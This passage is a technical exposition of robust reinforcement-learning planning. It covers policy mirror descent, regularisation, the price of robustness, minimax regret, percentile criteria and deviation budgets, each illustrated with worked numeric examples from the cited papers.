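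Panaganti and Kalathil suggest choosing the radius by testing. On a grid of icy tiles, they computed a robust policy for each radius from 0.1 to 1.6 and tested the policies in 1,000 games, with a 10% to 50% chance of a random action at each step. The policy for a radius of 1.2 won most often. They call this a total variation radius, but total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so 1.2 is presumably an L1 distance, equivalent to 0.6 in total variation. Tuning the radius this way is useful only if the test environment contains the failures that the agent will face later.

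### Robust policy mirror descent

Robust value iteration computes values first and derives a policy from them at the end. The method that Li and colleagues propose, *robust policy mirror descent*, improves a policy directly. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Find the worst kernel for the current policy and compute the robust action value Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy in the worst case.
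2. In each state, shift probability towards actions with higher robust values, with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy.

The penalty can take several forms. If it is the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, the second step has a simple formula:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp( η Q(s, a) ),

where η is the step size. In the two-route example with a radius of 0.01 and 100 exposed moves, left has a robust action value of 0.37 and right has 1. Starting from a coin toss with η = 1, the probability of going right rises to 0.65 after one iteration and 0.96 after five.

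When the policy changes, the worst kernel may change too, so it is not obvious that the update always helps. In a three-state example from Li and colleagues, the opponent can send the agent from one state to room A or room B. The cost in room B is always 1, while the cost in room A is more than 1 if the agent takes a bad action there and zero if it takes a good one. While the agent takes the bad action, the opponent sends it to A. Once the agent switches to the good action, the opponent sends it to B instead. The switch therefore lowers the agent's worst-case cost to 1 per visit, even though the agent no longer enters room A.

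A comparison that counts only the states the new policy visits in its own worst case would therefore miss the improvement. Li and colleagues instead compare the optimal policy with the current one under the current policy's worst kernel. The optimal policy does at least as well under that kernel as in its own worst case, which gives the lower bound on progress that the proof needs. They also show that no iteration lowers the robust value of any state.

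Their main convergence result requires an (s,a)-rectangular, compact uncertainty set, exact robust action values, and a starting distribution ρ that gives every state a positive probability. The step sizes must also grow by at least a fixed factor at each iteration. (The abstract describes them as "linearly increasing", but the theorem requires geometric growth.) The gap between the policy's average robust value and the best possible one is then at most a constant times

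(1 − (1 − γ)/M)ᵏ

after k iterations. M compares how much of its discounted time the optimal policy spends in a state with the probability that ρ gives this state, and takes the highest ratio over all states and kernels. If ρ is uniform, M is at most the number of states.

The guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, about 200 states and M at its upper limit, reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 92,000 iterations, compared with 459 rounds of robust value iteration. In the two-route example, a handful of updates is enough. Under the safe general rule, step sizes grow by a factor of about 20,000 per iteration in a problem of this size, so the update soon puts almost all the probability on the best action, as *robust policy iteration* does from the start. Grand-Clément bounds that method's error after t iterations by γᵗ times the initial error, but each iteration takes a lot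 of computation because the planner must solve the opponent's MDP.

Li and colleagues also prove convergence with a constant step size, using a squared-distance penalty. The bound then falls at the slower of two rates, 1/k and 1/√(ηk). Halving a bound that falls as 1/√(ηk) requires four times as many iterations or a step size four times as large.

These guarantees hold even if the uncertainty set is poorly chosen. With a KL set around the nominal two-route model, the method would converge to the policy of going left.

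### Robustness as regularisation

Finding the worst kernel at every update takes time. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that a planner can replace this search with *regularisation*, which means subtracting a penalty from the objective. For a fixed policy π, robust evaluation finds the largest values V that satisfy

V ≤ T_P V for every kernel P in the set,

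where T_P V is the right-hand side of the policy's Bellman equation under P. Since the inequality must hold for every kernel, only the lowest right-hand side matters. One can write this as the nominal right-hand side minus a penalty:

V ≤ T_nominal V − Ω(π, V).

The penalty Ω is the most the opponent can take away in one step. The same values V satisfy both conditions, so robust evaluation and regularised evaluation have the same solution.

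In the two-route example, the penalty at each chain state is σ times the value of the next state. With σ = 0.01 and 100 moves, the penalty discounted to the start is 0.0037 at the first chain state and rises to 0.0101 at the last, because the agent has more to lose near the reward. The 100 penalties add up to 0.64, the difference between left's nominal value of 1.01 and its robust value of 0.37.

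This approach saves time only if the planner can compute the penalty without searching for the worst kernel. Derman and colleagues give explicit penalties for uncertainty sets that are balls around the nominal model. They conclude that an algorithm using these penalties has a similar time complexity to its non-robust version.

When the transitions are uncertain, the penalty depends on the values V, because the damage from a slip depends on how much value the agent loses. The penalty depends only on the policy if just the rewards are uncertain. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already penalize the policy, for example to keep it from becoming too deterministic. Derman and colleagues show that such penalties correspond to robustness against uncertain rewards but do not account for uncertain transitions.

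In the two-route example, suppose the planner is unsure of the rewards for the two actions at the start, and the errors can form any vector of length up to 0.05. The worst case subtracts 0.05 · √(x² + (1 − x)²) from the value, where x is the probability of going left. This penalty is 0.05 for a deterministic choice and 0.035 for a coin toss, so it favours randomising. With nominal values of 1.01 for left and 1 for right, the best policy goes left 57% of the time. If moves on the left route's 100-move chain then slip 1% of the time, this policy is worth 0.64, compared with 1 for always going right.

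## What robustness costs when the model is right

In the two-route example, a robust planner goes right. If the moves along the chain never slip, it receives 1 instead of 1.01. The missing 0.01 is the *price of robustness*: the return that a robust policy gives up, compared with the nominal optimal policy, when the nominal model is correct. In symbols,

price = R(π_nom, P₀) − R(π_rob, P₀),

where P₀ is the nominal kernel, π_nom is the nominal optimal policy and π_rob is the policy that the robust planner chooses. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), which applies the idea to chemical engineering, credits the term to Bertsimas and Sim.

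Robust planning loses little return here when the nominal model is right, because going right is nearly optimal in that model and unaffected by slips. More generally, let V⋆ be the highest return in the nominal model, and suppose some policy earns at least V⋆ − η under every kernel in the uncertainty set. The robust planner chooses the policy with the highest robust value, so its choice also earns at least V⋆ − η under every kernel. The set includes the nominal kernel P₀, so the robust policy loses at most η when the model is right. For the route in Li and colleagues' example, η is the nominal advantage ε.

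Efficiency and robustness therefore trade off only if every safe policy is clearly worse than the nominal optimum. The original example does not meet this condition, but it would after a small change to the final reward.

### A more valuable distant reward

Suppose the reward at the end of the chain is worth L at the start, after discounting, and the nearby reward is still worth 1. Left is then worth L in the nominal model and L(1 − δ)ⁿ if each of the n moves slips with probability δ. A planner that guards against slips of up to δ goes right when

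L(1 − δ)ⁿ < 1,

and if the model was correct after all, it loses L − 1. For δ = 0.01 and n = 100, (1 − δ)ⁿ is 0.366, so the planner goes right for any L below 2.73.

| L | Left with slips | Robust choice | Price | Price as a share of L | Gain if slips occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.37 | right | 0.01 | 1% | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.48 | right | 0.30 | 23% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.73 | right | 1.00 | 50% | 0.27 |
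| 2.7 | 0.99 | right | 1.70 | 63% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.10 | left | 0 | 0% | none |

At L = 2, the robust planner loses half of the nominal return and gains 0.27 in the perturbed environment. At L = 2.7, it loses 1.70 and gains about 0.01. As L approaches 2.73, the loss approaches 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the nominal return, or about 63%, and the gain approaches zero because left and right are worth nearly the same in the worst case.

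The nominal return lost to robustness also jumps as the radius of the uncertainty set grows. With L = 2 and 100 moves, the planner goes left for radii up to 0.0069 and loses nothing. At a radius of 0.007 it goes right and, if the model is right, loses 1, which is half the nominal return. If the moves instead slip 0.7% of the time, going right gains less than 0.01.

### Upper limits on the price

The price can never exceed the nominal optimal policy's own worst-case loss. The reason is that π_rob has a robust value at least as high as π_nom's, and its nominal return is at least its robust value. Hence

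price ≤ V⋆ − V⋆_rob ≤ R(π_nom, P₀) − min over P in 𝒫 of R(π_nom, P),

where V⋆_rob is the best achievable robust value. At L = 2, the price and the gap V⋆ − V⋆_rob are both 1, and left's worst-case loss is 1.27. If a designer finds that the nominal policy loses at most 2% of its return anywhere in the set, robust planning can cost at most 2% as well, though it also has little to protect.

This inequality turns bounds on the effect of transition errors into bounds on the return a robust policy gives up when the model is right. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, Lobel and Parr's overlap bound limits a policy's loss from transition errors to 49.75, so a robust policy also gives up at most 49.75. It can give up nearly that much even when rewards are frequent. The earlier example had a risky option with a reward of 1 at every step until the agent slips, and a safe option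 with a reward of 0.99 at every step. If the safe reward is only 0.51, the safe option is worth 51, just above the risky option's 50.25 with slips, so the robust planner takes it. If there are no slips, the planner gives up 49 of the 100 that the risky option would have earned.

For long-run averages, Yang and colleagues prove a bound of σH₀, where σ is the radius and H₀ the bias span. This bound also limits how much reward per step a robust policy gives up when the model is right. In the earlier example where an agent needs ten steps on average to recover from a slip, that loss is at most 0.1 per step. Yang and colleagues also conclude that if σH₀ is below the loss the planner is willing to accept, a suitable nominal optimal policy is already robust enough. They assume that, for any given policy and kernel, the starting state does not affect which recurring states the agent ends up in, which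 excludes tasks with two or more separate dead ends.

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound the gap between the best ordinary value and the best robust value for discounted problems whose states can be any points in a closed region of space. Their uncertainty set contains all kernels within *Wasserstein distance* σ of the planner's estimate. In its simplest form this is the Kantorovich metric that Müller used, the least total of probability times distance that one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the estimate is correct, the gap is at most

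σ · K_r · (1 + γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK_P)].

Neufeld and Sester write the fraction as an infinite sum. K_r limits how fast the reward can change with the state, action and next state, and K_P limits how fast the distribution over next states can change with the state and action. If the estimate is wrong but the true kernel is in the set, the bound doubles.

The bound grows in proportion to the radius and does not depend on the number of dimensions. It holds only if γK_P is below 1, which roughly means that the distance between two nearby states must not grow too quickly from one step to the next. It also requires conditions on the estimated kernel, and stronger ones if rewards are unbounded. In Neufeld and Sester's example, which easily satisfies these conditions, a player repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets on whether the next toss will show more heads than the last. Each toss is independent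 of the state and the bet, so K_P is 0. K_r is 1, and with γ = 0.45, the gap is at most about 2.6 times the radius.

A cart next to a drainage channel is a much less favourable case. Suppose the states are positions in the courtyard, one unit apart, with a channel square beside each square of the route. In one step, a cart on the route moves forward one unit while a cart in the channel stays put, so the distance between them grows from 1 to √2. K_P is therefore at least 1.41, and the bound no longer applies once γ is above about 0.71. A sparse reward also makes K_r large, because the reward jumps from zero to its full size between neighbouring squares. The bound therefore gives the least assurance that a robust policy will lose little reward under a correct model when a problem has nearby dead ends and a single distant reward.

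### Minimax regret

When the price is high, it is less obvious that the planner should maximise the worst-case return. A common alternative is *minimax regret*. The *regret* of a policy under a kernel is the best return achievable under that kernel minus the policy's own return. The planner picks the policy whose largest regret over all the kernels in the set is smallest. For L = 2 and the two kernels with and without slips, this gives:

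| Policy | Return without slips | Return with slips | Regret without slips | Regret with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left with probability 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Left has a maximum regret of 0.27 and right has one of 1, so a planner that must choose a single route goes left. If it may randomise, it can do better by making the two regrets equal. Let x be the probability of going left and s = (1 − δ)ⁿ the chance of completing the chain. The regret is (1 − x)(L − 1) without slips and x(1 − Ls) with them, and the two are equal when

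x = (L − 1) / [L(1 − s)].

For L = 2 this is 0.79. Adding all the slip probabilities between 0 and 0.01 to the set would not change the answer, since the regret is greatest at either 0 or 0.01.

In the original example, with L = 1.01, minimax regret and worst-case planning both favour going right. Going left has a regret of 0.63 if there are slips, while going right has a regret of 0.01 if there are none. A planner that minimises maximum regret and can randomise goes left only 1.6% of the time. If the planner must choose a single route, the two criteria disagree for L between 1.46 and 2.73.

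Worst-case planning and minimax regret give different answers because they weigh missed opportunities differently. Worst-case planning compares the lowest return of each route, 0.73 and 1, and ignores how much going left earns if the chain is safe. It suits a planner who would not accept a lower return in bad conditions for any gain in good ones. Minimax regret counts a unit of return equally under every kernel, whether the agent loses it by slipping or by being careful.

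Neither criterion uses the probability of each kernel. A planner that assigns probability q to the kernel with slips and maximises expected return would go right only if q is above 79%, compared with 1.6% in the original example. These thresholds equal the probabilities of going left under minimax regret, because the same equation determines both. If the engineers think slips are unlikely, worst-case planning is hard to justify by average performance at L = 2, though it was easy to justify at L = 1.01.

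Minimax regret has a weakness too. Adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the agent could also take a sledge that works only on a slippery surface and is worth 0 without slips and 2 with them. Left's regret with slips then rises from 0.27 to 1.27, because the agent could have taken the sledge. Right's regret is now 1 in both cases, and the sledge has a regret of 2 without slips. A planner choosing a single option therefore switches from left to right, even though neither route's return has changed.

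Minimax regret is also difficult to calculate in larger problems. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a Bellman equation for regret in tasks where the agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Its dynamic programming method is exact when the uncertainties are independent, but trades solution quality against computing time when they are coupled.

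Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best policy with one fixed action per state is NP-hard for a finite list of possible MDPs. Their proof translates a logical formula into a list of MDPs for which a zero-regret policy exists only if the formula can be true.

Lutz and colleagues mainly study how to avoid this compromise by preparing a few policies in advance and choosing one when the conditions are known. A rescue team, for instance, may not learn which roads a disaster has blocked until just before it sets off, but it can have a plan ready for different cases. In their experiments, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and often left almost none. In the two-route example, two plans eliminate regret if someone can check before departure whether the moves slip.

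### Compromises between nominal and worst-case return

A planner that has to commit to one policy can instead look at every efficient compromise before choosing. A compromise is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, take nominal return and worst-case return as the two measures. They object that ordinary worst-case planning treats the nominal parameters as just one more member of the uncertainty set, even though these may be close to the truth. Their planner maximises

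λ · (nominal return) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case return)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. At L = 2, left is the better choice whenever λ is above 0.21.

If only the rewards are uncertain, and the errors in different states are independent, Xu and Mannor can compute every efficient compromise. Under a fixed policy, the agent visits states with the same frequencies whatever the rewards turn out to be, so both measures depend on the same visit frequencies. The problem is then a linear program whose objective changes with λ. Its optimal value is piecewise linear in λ, so a finite number of policies covers all the weights, and an algorithm can move from one to the next without starting again. In theory the number of steps can be exponential, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

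They applied it to a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears, where the operator decides at each stage whether to replace it. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has a cost of 16.79 if the cost estimates are correct and 29.28 in the worst case. The most robust policy costs 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. Full robustness therefore raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% each. Intermediate policies offer partial protection.

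Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder, because the best compromise may depend on how the agent reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent first moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. From state 2, it goes to a reward of 10 in the nominal model but to state 5 in the worst case. From state 3, it always goes to state 5. The agent's only choice is at state 5, where a safe action is worth 5 and a risky action is worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The planner gives equal weight to nominal and worst-case return, so it maximises their sum.

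An agent that reaches state 5 through state 3 should take the risky action, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that gets there through state 2 should take the safe one. In the nominal model it would never have reached state 5 by that route, so its choice there affects only the worst-case return, where 5 is better than 4. The averages over both routes are as follows:

| Choice at state 5 | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
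|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe after state 2, risky after state 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The policy with memory earns as much as the risky policy in the nominal model and more in the worst case. No policy that ignores the route can match it, even one that randomises at state 5. The Bellman equation doesn't suit this problem because it assigns one value to each state, regardless of the route taken to it.

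Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem is intractable. Grand-Clément reports similar formal results for two different kernels, showing that maximising either the average or the lower of the two returns is NP-hard. If only the rewards differ, averaging them produces an ordinary MDP that the planner can solve efficiently.

A policy with the best worst-case reward can still give up reward in one model without gaining any in another. An example in Grand-Clément's notes can be pictured as two buttons. In one model the first button gives a reward of 1 and the second does nothing, while in the other the second button gives 4 and the first does nothing. The run ends when the agent gets a reward, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. An agent that presses the first button once and then the second gets 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. An agent that presses the first button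 twice before trying the second gets 1 in both models. No policy can guarantee more than 1, so both are optimal in the worst case, but the extra press gains nothing in the first model and loses 1 in the second.

In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for breaking such ties. Among the policies with the best worst-case return, the planner chooses one that also achieves the highest return under transition probabilities that are not fully adversarial. They prove that such a policy always exists and compute it with little more computation than robust value iteration needs. The rule recovers only the return that the planner can gain without lowering its worst-case return. At L = 2.7, right is better than left in the worst case by about 0.01, so there is no tie and the planner still gives up 1.70.

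### Percentile criteria

If the planner can say how likely the different kernels are, it can also ask for a return that it will achieve with high probability instead of with certainty. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this type. For a confidence level c, the planner finds the policy with the highest figure y such that

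Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ c.

The probability in the percentile criterion refers to the planner's uncertainty about the kernel P. R(π, P) is still an average over runs under that kernel, so the criterion does not protect against bad luck in a single run. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the criterion as somewhat less pessimistic than worst-case planning. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) cites Delage and Mannor for the result that optimising it is NP-hard.

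Take L = 2 again, and suppose the planner thinks there is a 5% chance that moves slip 1% of the time and a 95% chance that they never slip. At a confidence level of 90%, left guarantees a return of 2 and right guarantees 1, so the planner goes left. If that 5% chance were 15% instead, left would guarantee only 0.73, and the planner would go right. A planner that maximizes expected return would still go left, because it switches to right only when the chance exceeds 79%.

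The percentile criterion does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. In the original example, with L = 1.01 and a 5% chance of slips, left guarantees 1.01 at the 90% level and right guarantees 1. So the planner goes left to gain 0.01, even though it would lose 0.63 if the moves slip. An expected-return planner would go right, because 5% is above its threshold of 1.6%. A percentile criterion can therefore be more cautious than expected return in some problems and less cautious in others.

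With a continuous range of possible slip probabilities, test data determine the guarantee directly. Suppose all 100 moves share the same slip probability, and before any tests every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After N moves without a slip, the probability is 95% that the true value is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(N+1)). Left therefore guarantees a return of

L · 0.05^(100/(N+1))

at the 95% level. For L = 2, this exceeds 1 after 432 moves without a slip, or fewer than five complete crossings. For L = 1.01 it takes about 30,100 moves, or 301 crossings. The more valuable the distant reward is compared with the nearby one, the less evidence the planner needs before it takes the long route.

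A rectangular uncertainty set requires separate evidence for each move. With such a set, the planner would need over 430 trials of every move before going left at L = 2, even at a confidence level of 95% per move. After five crossings without a slip, it would still go right and would lose 1 if the model is correct.

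## When worst-case planning gives up on a distant reward

In the two-route example, an overcautious planner still gets the nearby reward of 1. If the distant reward is the only one, the same caution can lead it to do nothing, even when trying for the reward would very probably succeed. A rectangular worst case applies the full error at every step, so over a long enough route almost any error brings the worst-case chance of success close to zero.

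### The radius as an extra discount

As shown earlier, a total variation radius of σ lowers the effective discount factor from γ to γ(1 − σ) on a chain of certain moves. Something similar is true when the nominal transitions are random. In any state, the opponent can leave a share 1 − σ of the nominal distribution as it is and send the remaining σ to the state with the lowest value. This changes the distribution by at most σ, so

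worst expected value ≤ (1 − σ) · (nominal expected value) + σ · (lowest value).

If rewards are never negative and the model contains a dead end worth 0, the last term disappears. A policy's robust value is then at most its nominal value recalculated with the discount factor γ(1 − σ). A reward d steps away keeps at most (1 − σ)ᵈ of its nominal value. With σ = 0.01, that limit is 37% at 100 steps and 0.004% at 1,000. Rewards much more than 1/σ steps away therefore hardly affect the robust planner's plan.

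Shi et al., in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for rewards between 0 and 1. For any policy, the difference between the highest and lowest robust values of any two states is at most

1 / (γ · max(1 − γ, σ)).

A short calculation shows where the σ comes from. Let M be this difference. In the best state, the agent receives at most 1 immediately. The next state is worth at most M more than the worst state, and the opponent can remove a share σ of that advantage by sending the agent to the worst state. Hence M ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)M, which gives M ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). This limit is never above the one that Shi et al. state. For σ = 0.01, the figures are:

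| γ | Limit without robustness, 1/(1 − γ) | Limit of Shi et al. | Limit from the short calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 101 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100.01 | 99.0 |

Raising the discount factor γ normally makes a planner give more weight to distant rewards. With a radius of 0.01, however, the best state is worth at most about 100 rewards more than the worst, whatever the value of γ.

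Shi et al. use their limit to show that a larger radius can make a robust policy easier to learn. For a given accuracy, the number of samples in their guarantee is proportional to 1/[(1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ)], apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.999, the guarantee requires about a tenth as many samples at a radius of 0.01 as at a radius of zero. A larger radius makes the values to be estimated vary less from state to state, which both reduces the number of samples needed and makes the policy short-sighted.

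### A goal a thousand steps away

Suppose reaching a goal 1,000 steps away gives a reward of 1, setting out gives a reward of −0.001, and staying put gives 0. A slip ends the attempt, and there is no discounting. The nominal model contains no slips, so the attempt has a nominal value of 0.999.

At a radius of 0.01, the worst-case chance of arriving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. That is less than the penalty for setting out, so the robust planner stays put. If the true slip probability is 0.0001, the attempt would succeed 90% of the time, and the planner gives up an expected 0.904 by staying. If it is 0.01, staying saves the planner slightly less than 0.001.

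With stakes this uneven, a planner that maximises expected return would set out even if it assigned the milder slip probability just over a 0.1% chance of being correct.

The radius in this example is not unusually large. About 300 slip-free trials of a step would justify it at 95% confidence. The planner sets out only if the radius is below 0.0069, which requires 434 slip-free trials of every step. It would also set out if the designer could rule out slips on most of the route. If only 50 steps have a radius of 0.01 and the rest have a radius of zero, the chance of arriving is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

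### A budget for deviations

Often the designer cannot say which steps are wrong but doubts that all of them are. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits how many times the parameters may deviate from their nominal values. The opponent chooses where the deviations occur, up to a limit of D, and every other step follows the nominal model. Setting D to zero gives ordinary planning, and setting it high enough to cover every step gives the rectangular worst case.

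On a chain where each deviation adds a slip probability of 0.01, a distant reward worth L has a worst-case value of L · 0.99ᴰ with D deviations. The chain's length matters only if it is shorter than the deviation budget. The next table applies this formula to three problems: the two-route example with L = 1.01, the variant with L = 2, and the distant goal after subtracting the cost of setting out. The first two have 100 exposed moves.

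| Deviations allowed | L = 1.01 (alternative worth 1) | L = 2 (alternative worth 1) | Goal 1,000 steps away (alternative worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 1.98 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.90 | 0.950 |
| All steps | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.001 |

With a budget of five, the planner takes the long route for L = 2 and sets out for the distant goal. It still goes right in the original example, because even one deviation eliminates the advantage of 0.01. The budget therefore keeps the planner's useful caution in that example while removing its excessive caution in the other two problems.

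Mannor and colleagues also give a way to choose the budget. Suppose each step deviates independently, and let A be the expected number of deviations. With a probability of at least 1 − p, the actual number is at most

A + (c/3) · [1 + √(1 + 18A/c)], where c = log(1/p).

If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of deviating, then A = 1. At 99% confidence the formula gives 5.9, so a budget of five is enough. For 10,000 steps with the same chance of deviating, it gives 131.9. The budget grows much more slowly than the number of steps.

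The formula assumes that moves deviate independently. If a simulator leaves out slipping, every move on the route deviates. For L = 2, the planner would then calculate a value of at least 1.90, but the actual value would be 0.73. Even the milder environment in the 1,000-step example exceeds a budget of five, because all 1,000 steps have a slip probability of 0.0001 instead of zero.

For errors of that kind, Mannor and colleagues propose *continuous deviations*, where a small deviation uses only part of a unit of the budget. A slip probability of 0.0001 is a hundredth of the largest allowed deviation, so 1,000 such steps use ten units, and a budget of ten covers the true environment. The opponent does the most damage by concentrating that budget on ten steps, which leaves a 90.4% chance of arriving, compared with 90.5% if the budget is spread evenly over the route. The planner still sets out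 because even the worst case leaves a high chance of arriving.

### Planning with a deviation budget

The problem has two versions, which differ in when the opponent chooses the deviating states. In the *non-adaptive* version, it chooses them before the run starts. In the *adaptive* version, it chooses during the run, and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, the agent loses 1 if a deviation occurs in the room it enters, and the opponent can cause only one deviation. The expected loss is 1 against an adaptive opponent, which waits to see which room the agent enters, and ½ against a non-adaptive opponent, which has to guess. On a chain with a single route, both versions give the same value.

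The adaptive version can be solved backwards from the end, like an ordinary MDP, by adding the remaining budget d to the state. For each action, the planner compares two figures:

- the expected return if this step follows the nominal model and d deviations remain
- the lowest expected return if this step deviates and d − 1 deviations remain

The smaller figure is the action's worst-case value, and the planner chooses the action with the highest one. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the budget. The policy can depend on d, so an agent can take more risks after the opponent has used up its deviations.

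To use such a policy, the agent has to know when a deviation occurs. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm. A slip probability that rises from zero to 0.01 is harder to notice, because the agent still doesn't slip 99 times out of 100. Missing the change makes no difference on the chain, where the agent has no choices left, but it could matter in a problem with detours.

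Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. An average of ten customers arrive per day, but on rare days a rush brings 20. The shop pays for storage and for every customer it turns away. With a budget near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as the optimal policy for the true probability of a rush. Policies based on the assumption of no rushes, or of up to one every day, did worse. The rushes in this test were independent, as the method for choosing the budget assumes.

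The non-adaptive version better describes a fixed environment with a few wrong probabilities, but it is much harder to solve. Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if each state's uncertainty set contains only the mixtures of two possibilities. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the policy may randomise.

If the agent can't randomise, planning is hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke prove in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two time periods and an opponent who can change only one reward. In their construction, the agent lands at random in one of 3n states and then picks one of n rooms, each with a reward of 1. The opponent removes the reward from the room the agent is most likely to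 enter. The agent's best defence is to make all rooms equally likely, which guarantees an expected reward of 1 − 1/n. An agent that can randomise does this by picking a room uniformly at random. An agent with a fixed choice in each state has to sort the 3n states into n groups of equal total probability, and deciding whether such a grouping exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

Wu and colleagues give an algorithm for this two-period case that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best achievable worst-case return. They show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction for longer problems with more deviations. If transition probabilities are uncertain, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case return above zero, even with a budget of two. The general problem is harder still. Under standard assumptions, one cannot write it as a mixed-integer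 program of reasonable size, which rules out a common practical method for solving NP-hard problems.

These results concern worst-case instances, and the chain is not one. But in a larger model, a designer who wants an efficient exact method would have to use the adaptive version, which gives the opponent more power than a fixed environment has.

### Errors with shared causes

A budget suits errors that are rare and unrelated. Errors often have a common cause, however. A patient's genetics, for instance, may affect how the disease progresses from every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model this with a small number of *factors*. Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and each transition distribution is a weighted average of them:

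P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known and the factors are uncertain. When the opponent changes a factor, every transition that uses that factor changes. With one factor for each state and action, this formula can express any uncertainty set, so the general problem is as hard as before. Goyal and Grand-Clement make it tractable by assuming that the opponent chooses each factor independently of the others, an assumption they call *r-rectangularity*.

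For each factor, the algorithm finds the allowed distribution that gives the next state the lowest average value. It then combines these averages using the known weights, picks the best action in each state, and repeats both steps. The values converge as in robust value iteration, and at least one optimal robust policy is deterministic.

Sharing factors does not by itself reduce pessimism. A factor's lowest average depends on the values of the next states but not on the state that the agent is leaving. If the opponent could choose the factor again in every state, it would therefore make the same choice each time, and the robust values would stay the same. A factor set gives higher robust values than a rectangular set only if it allows smaller errors in the individual transitions.

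The 1,000-step route has the same difficulty. Suppose all steps share one unknown slip probability between 0 and 0.01. The worst case is still 0.01 at every step, and the planner still stays put. (The factors of Goyal and Grand-Clement could not express this shared probability directly, since each step leads to a different state.)

Sharing one estimate across steps still lets the planner learn faster from data, as in the earlier example of the cart's tyres. At 95% confidence, a single crossing without a slip implies at least a 5% chance of arriving, which is 50 times the chance needed to justify the cost of setting out. A planner that estimates each step separately would need 434 such crossings to justify setting out.

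Goyal and Grand-Clement compared their method with an s-rectangular one on two problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine, and in the other, a doctor chooses between three drug doses for a patient who can be in one of five states of health or dead. The next table shows the returns, scaled so that the nominal optimal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. τ is the largest error allowed in any single probability. It applies to the factors in their method and to the transitions in the s-rectangular one.

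| Problem | τ | Factor policy: nominal | Factor policy: worst case | s-rectangular policy: nominal | s-rectangular policy: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 100.00 | 94.40 | 99.28 | 91.90 |
| Machine | 0.07 | 100.00 | 92.21 | 98.53 | 89.09 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 100.00 | 90.04 | 97.81 | 86.62 |
| Patient | 0.05 | 100.00 | 50.26 | 91.48 | 52.09 |
| Patient | 0.07 | 92.92 | 42.29 | 91.35 | 44.39 |
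| Patient | 0.09 | 92.92 | 36.56 | 89.56 | 38.69 |

The factor policy does better in every row of the nominal columns, which are directly comparable. The worst-case columns can't be compared directly because each policy is evaluated under the worst kernel in its own uncertainty set. On the machine problem, the factor policy is identical to the nominal optimal policy, so the method adds no caution.

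For the patient at τ = 0.09, the factor policy gives up 7.08 of the nominal return and raises the worst case over the factor set by only 0.93, from 35.63 to 36.56. The s-rectangular policy gives up 10.44 and raises the worst case over its own set by 7.18. When each policy is judged over the set it was designed for, the s-rectangular policy gains more worst-case return per unit of nominal return given up.

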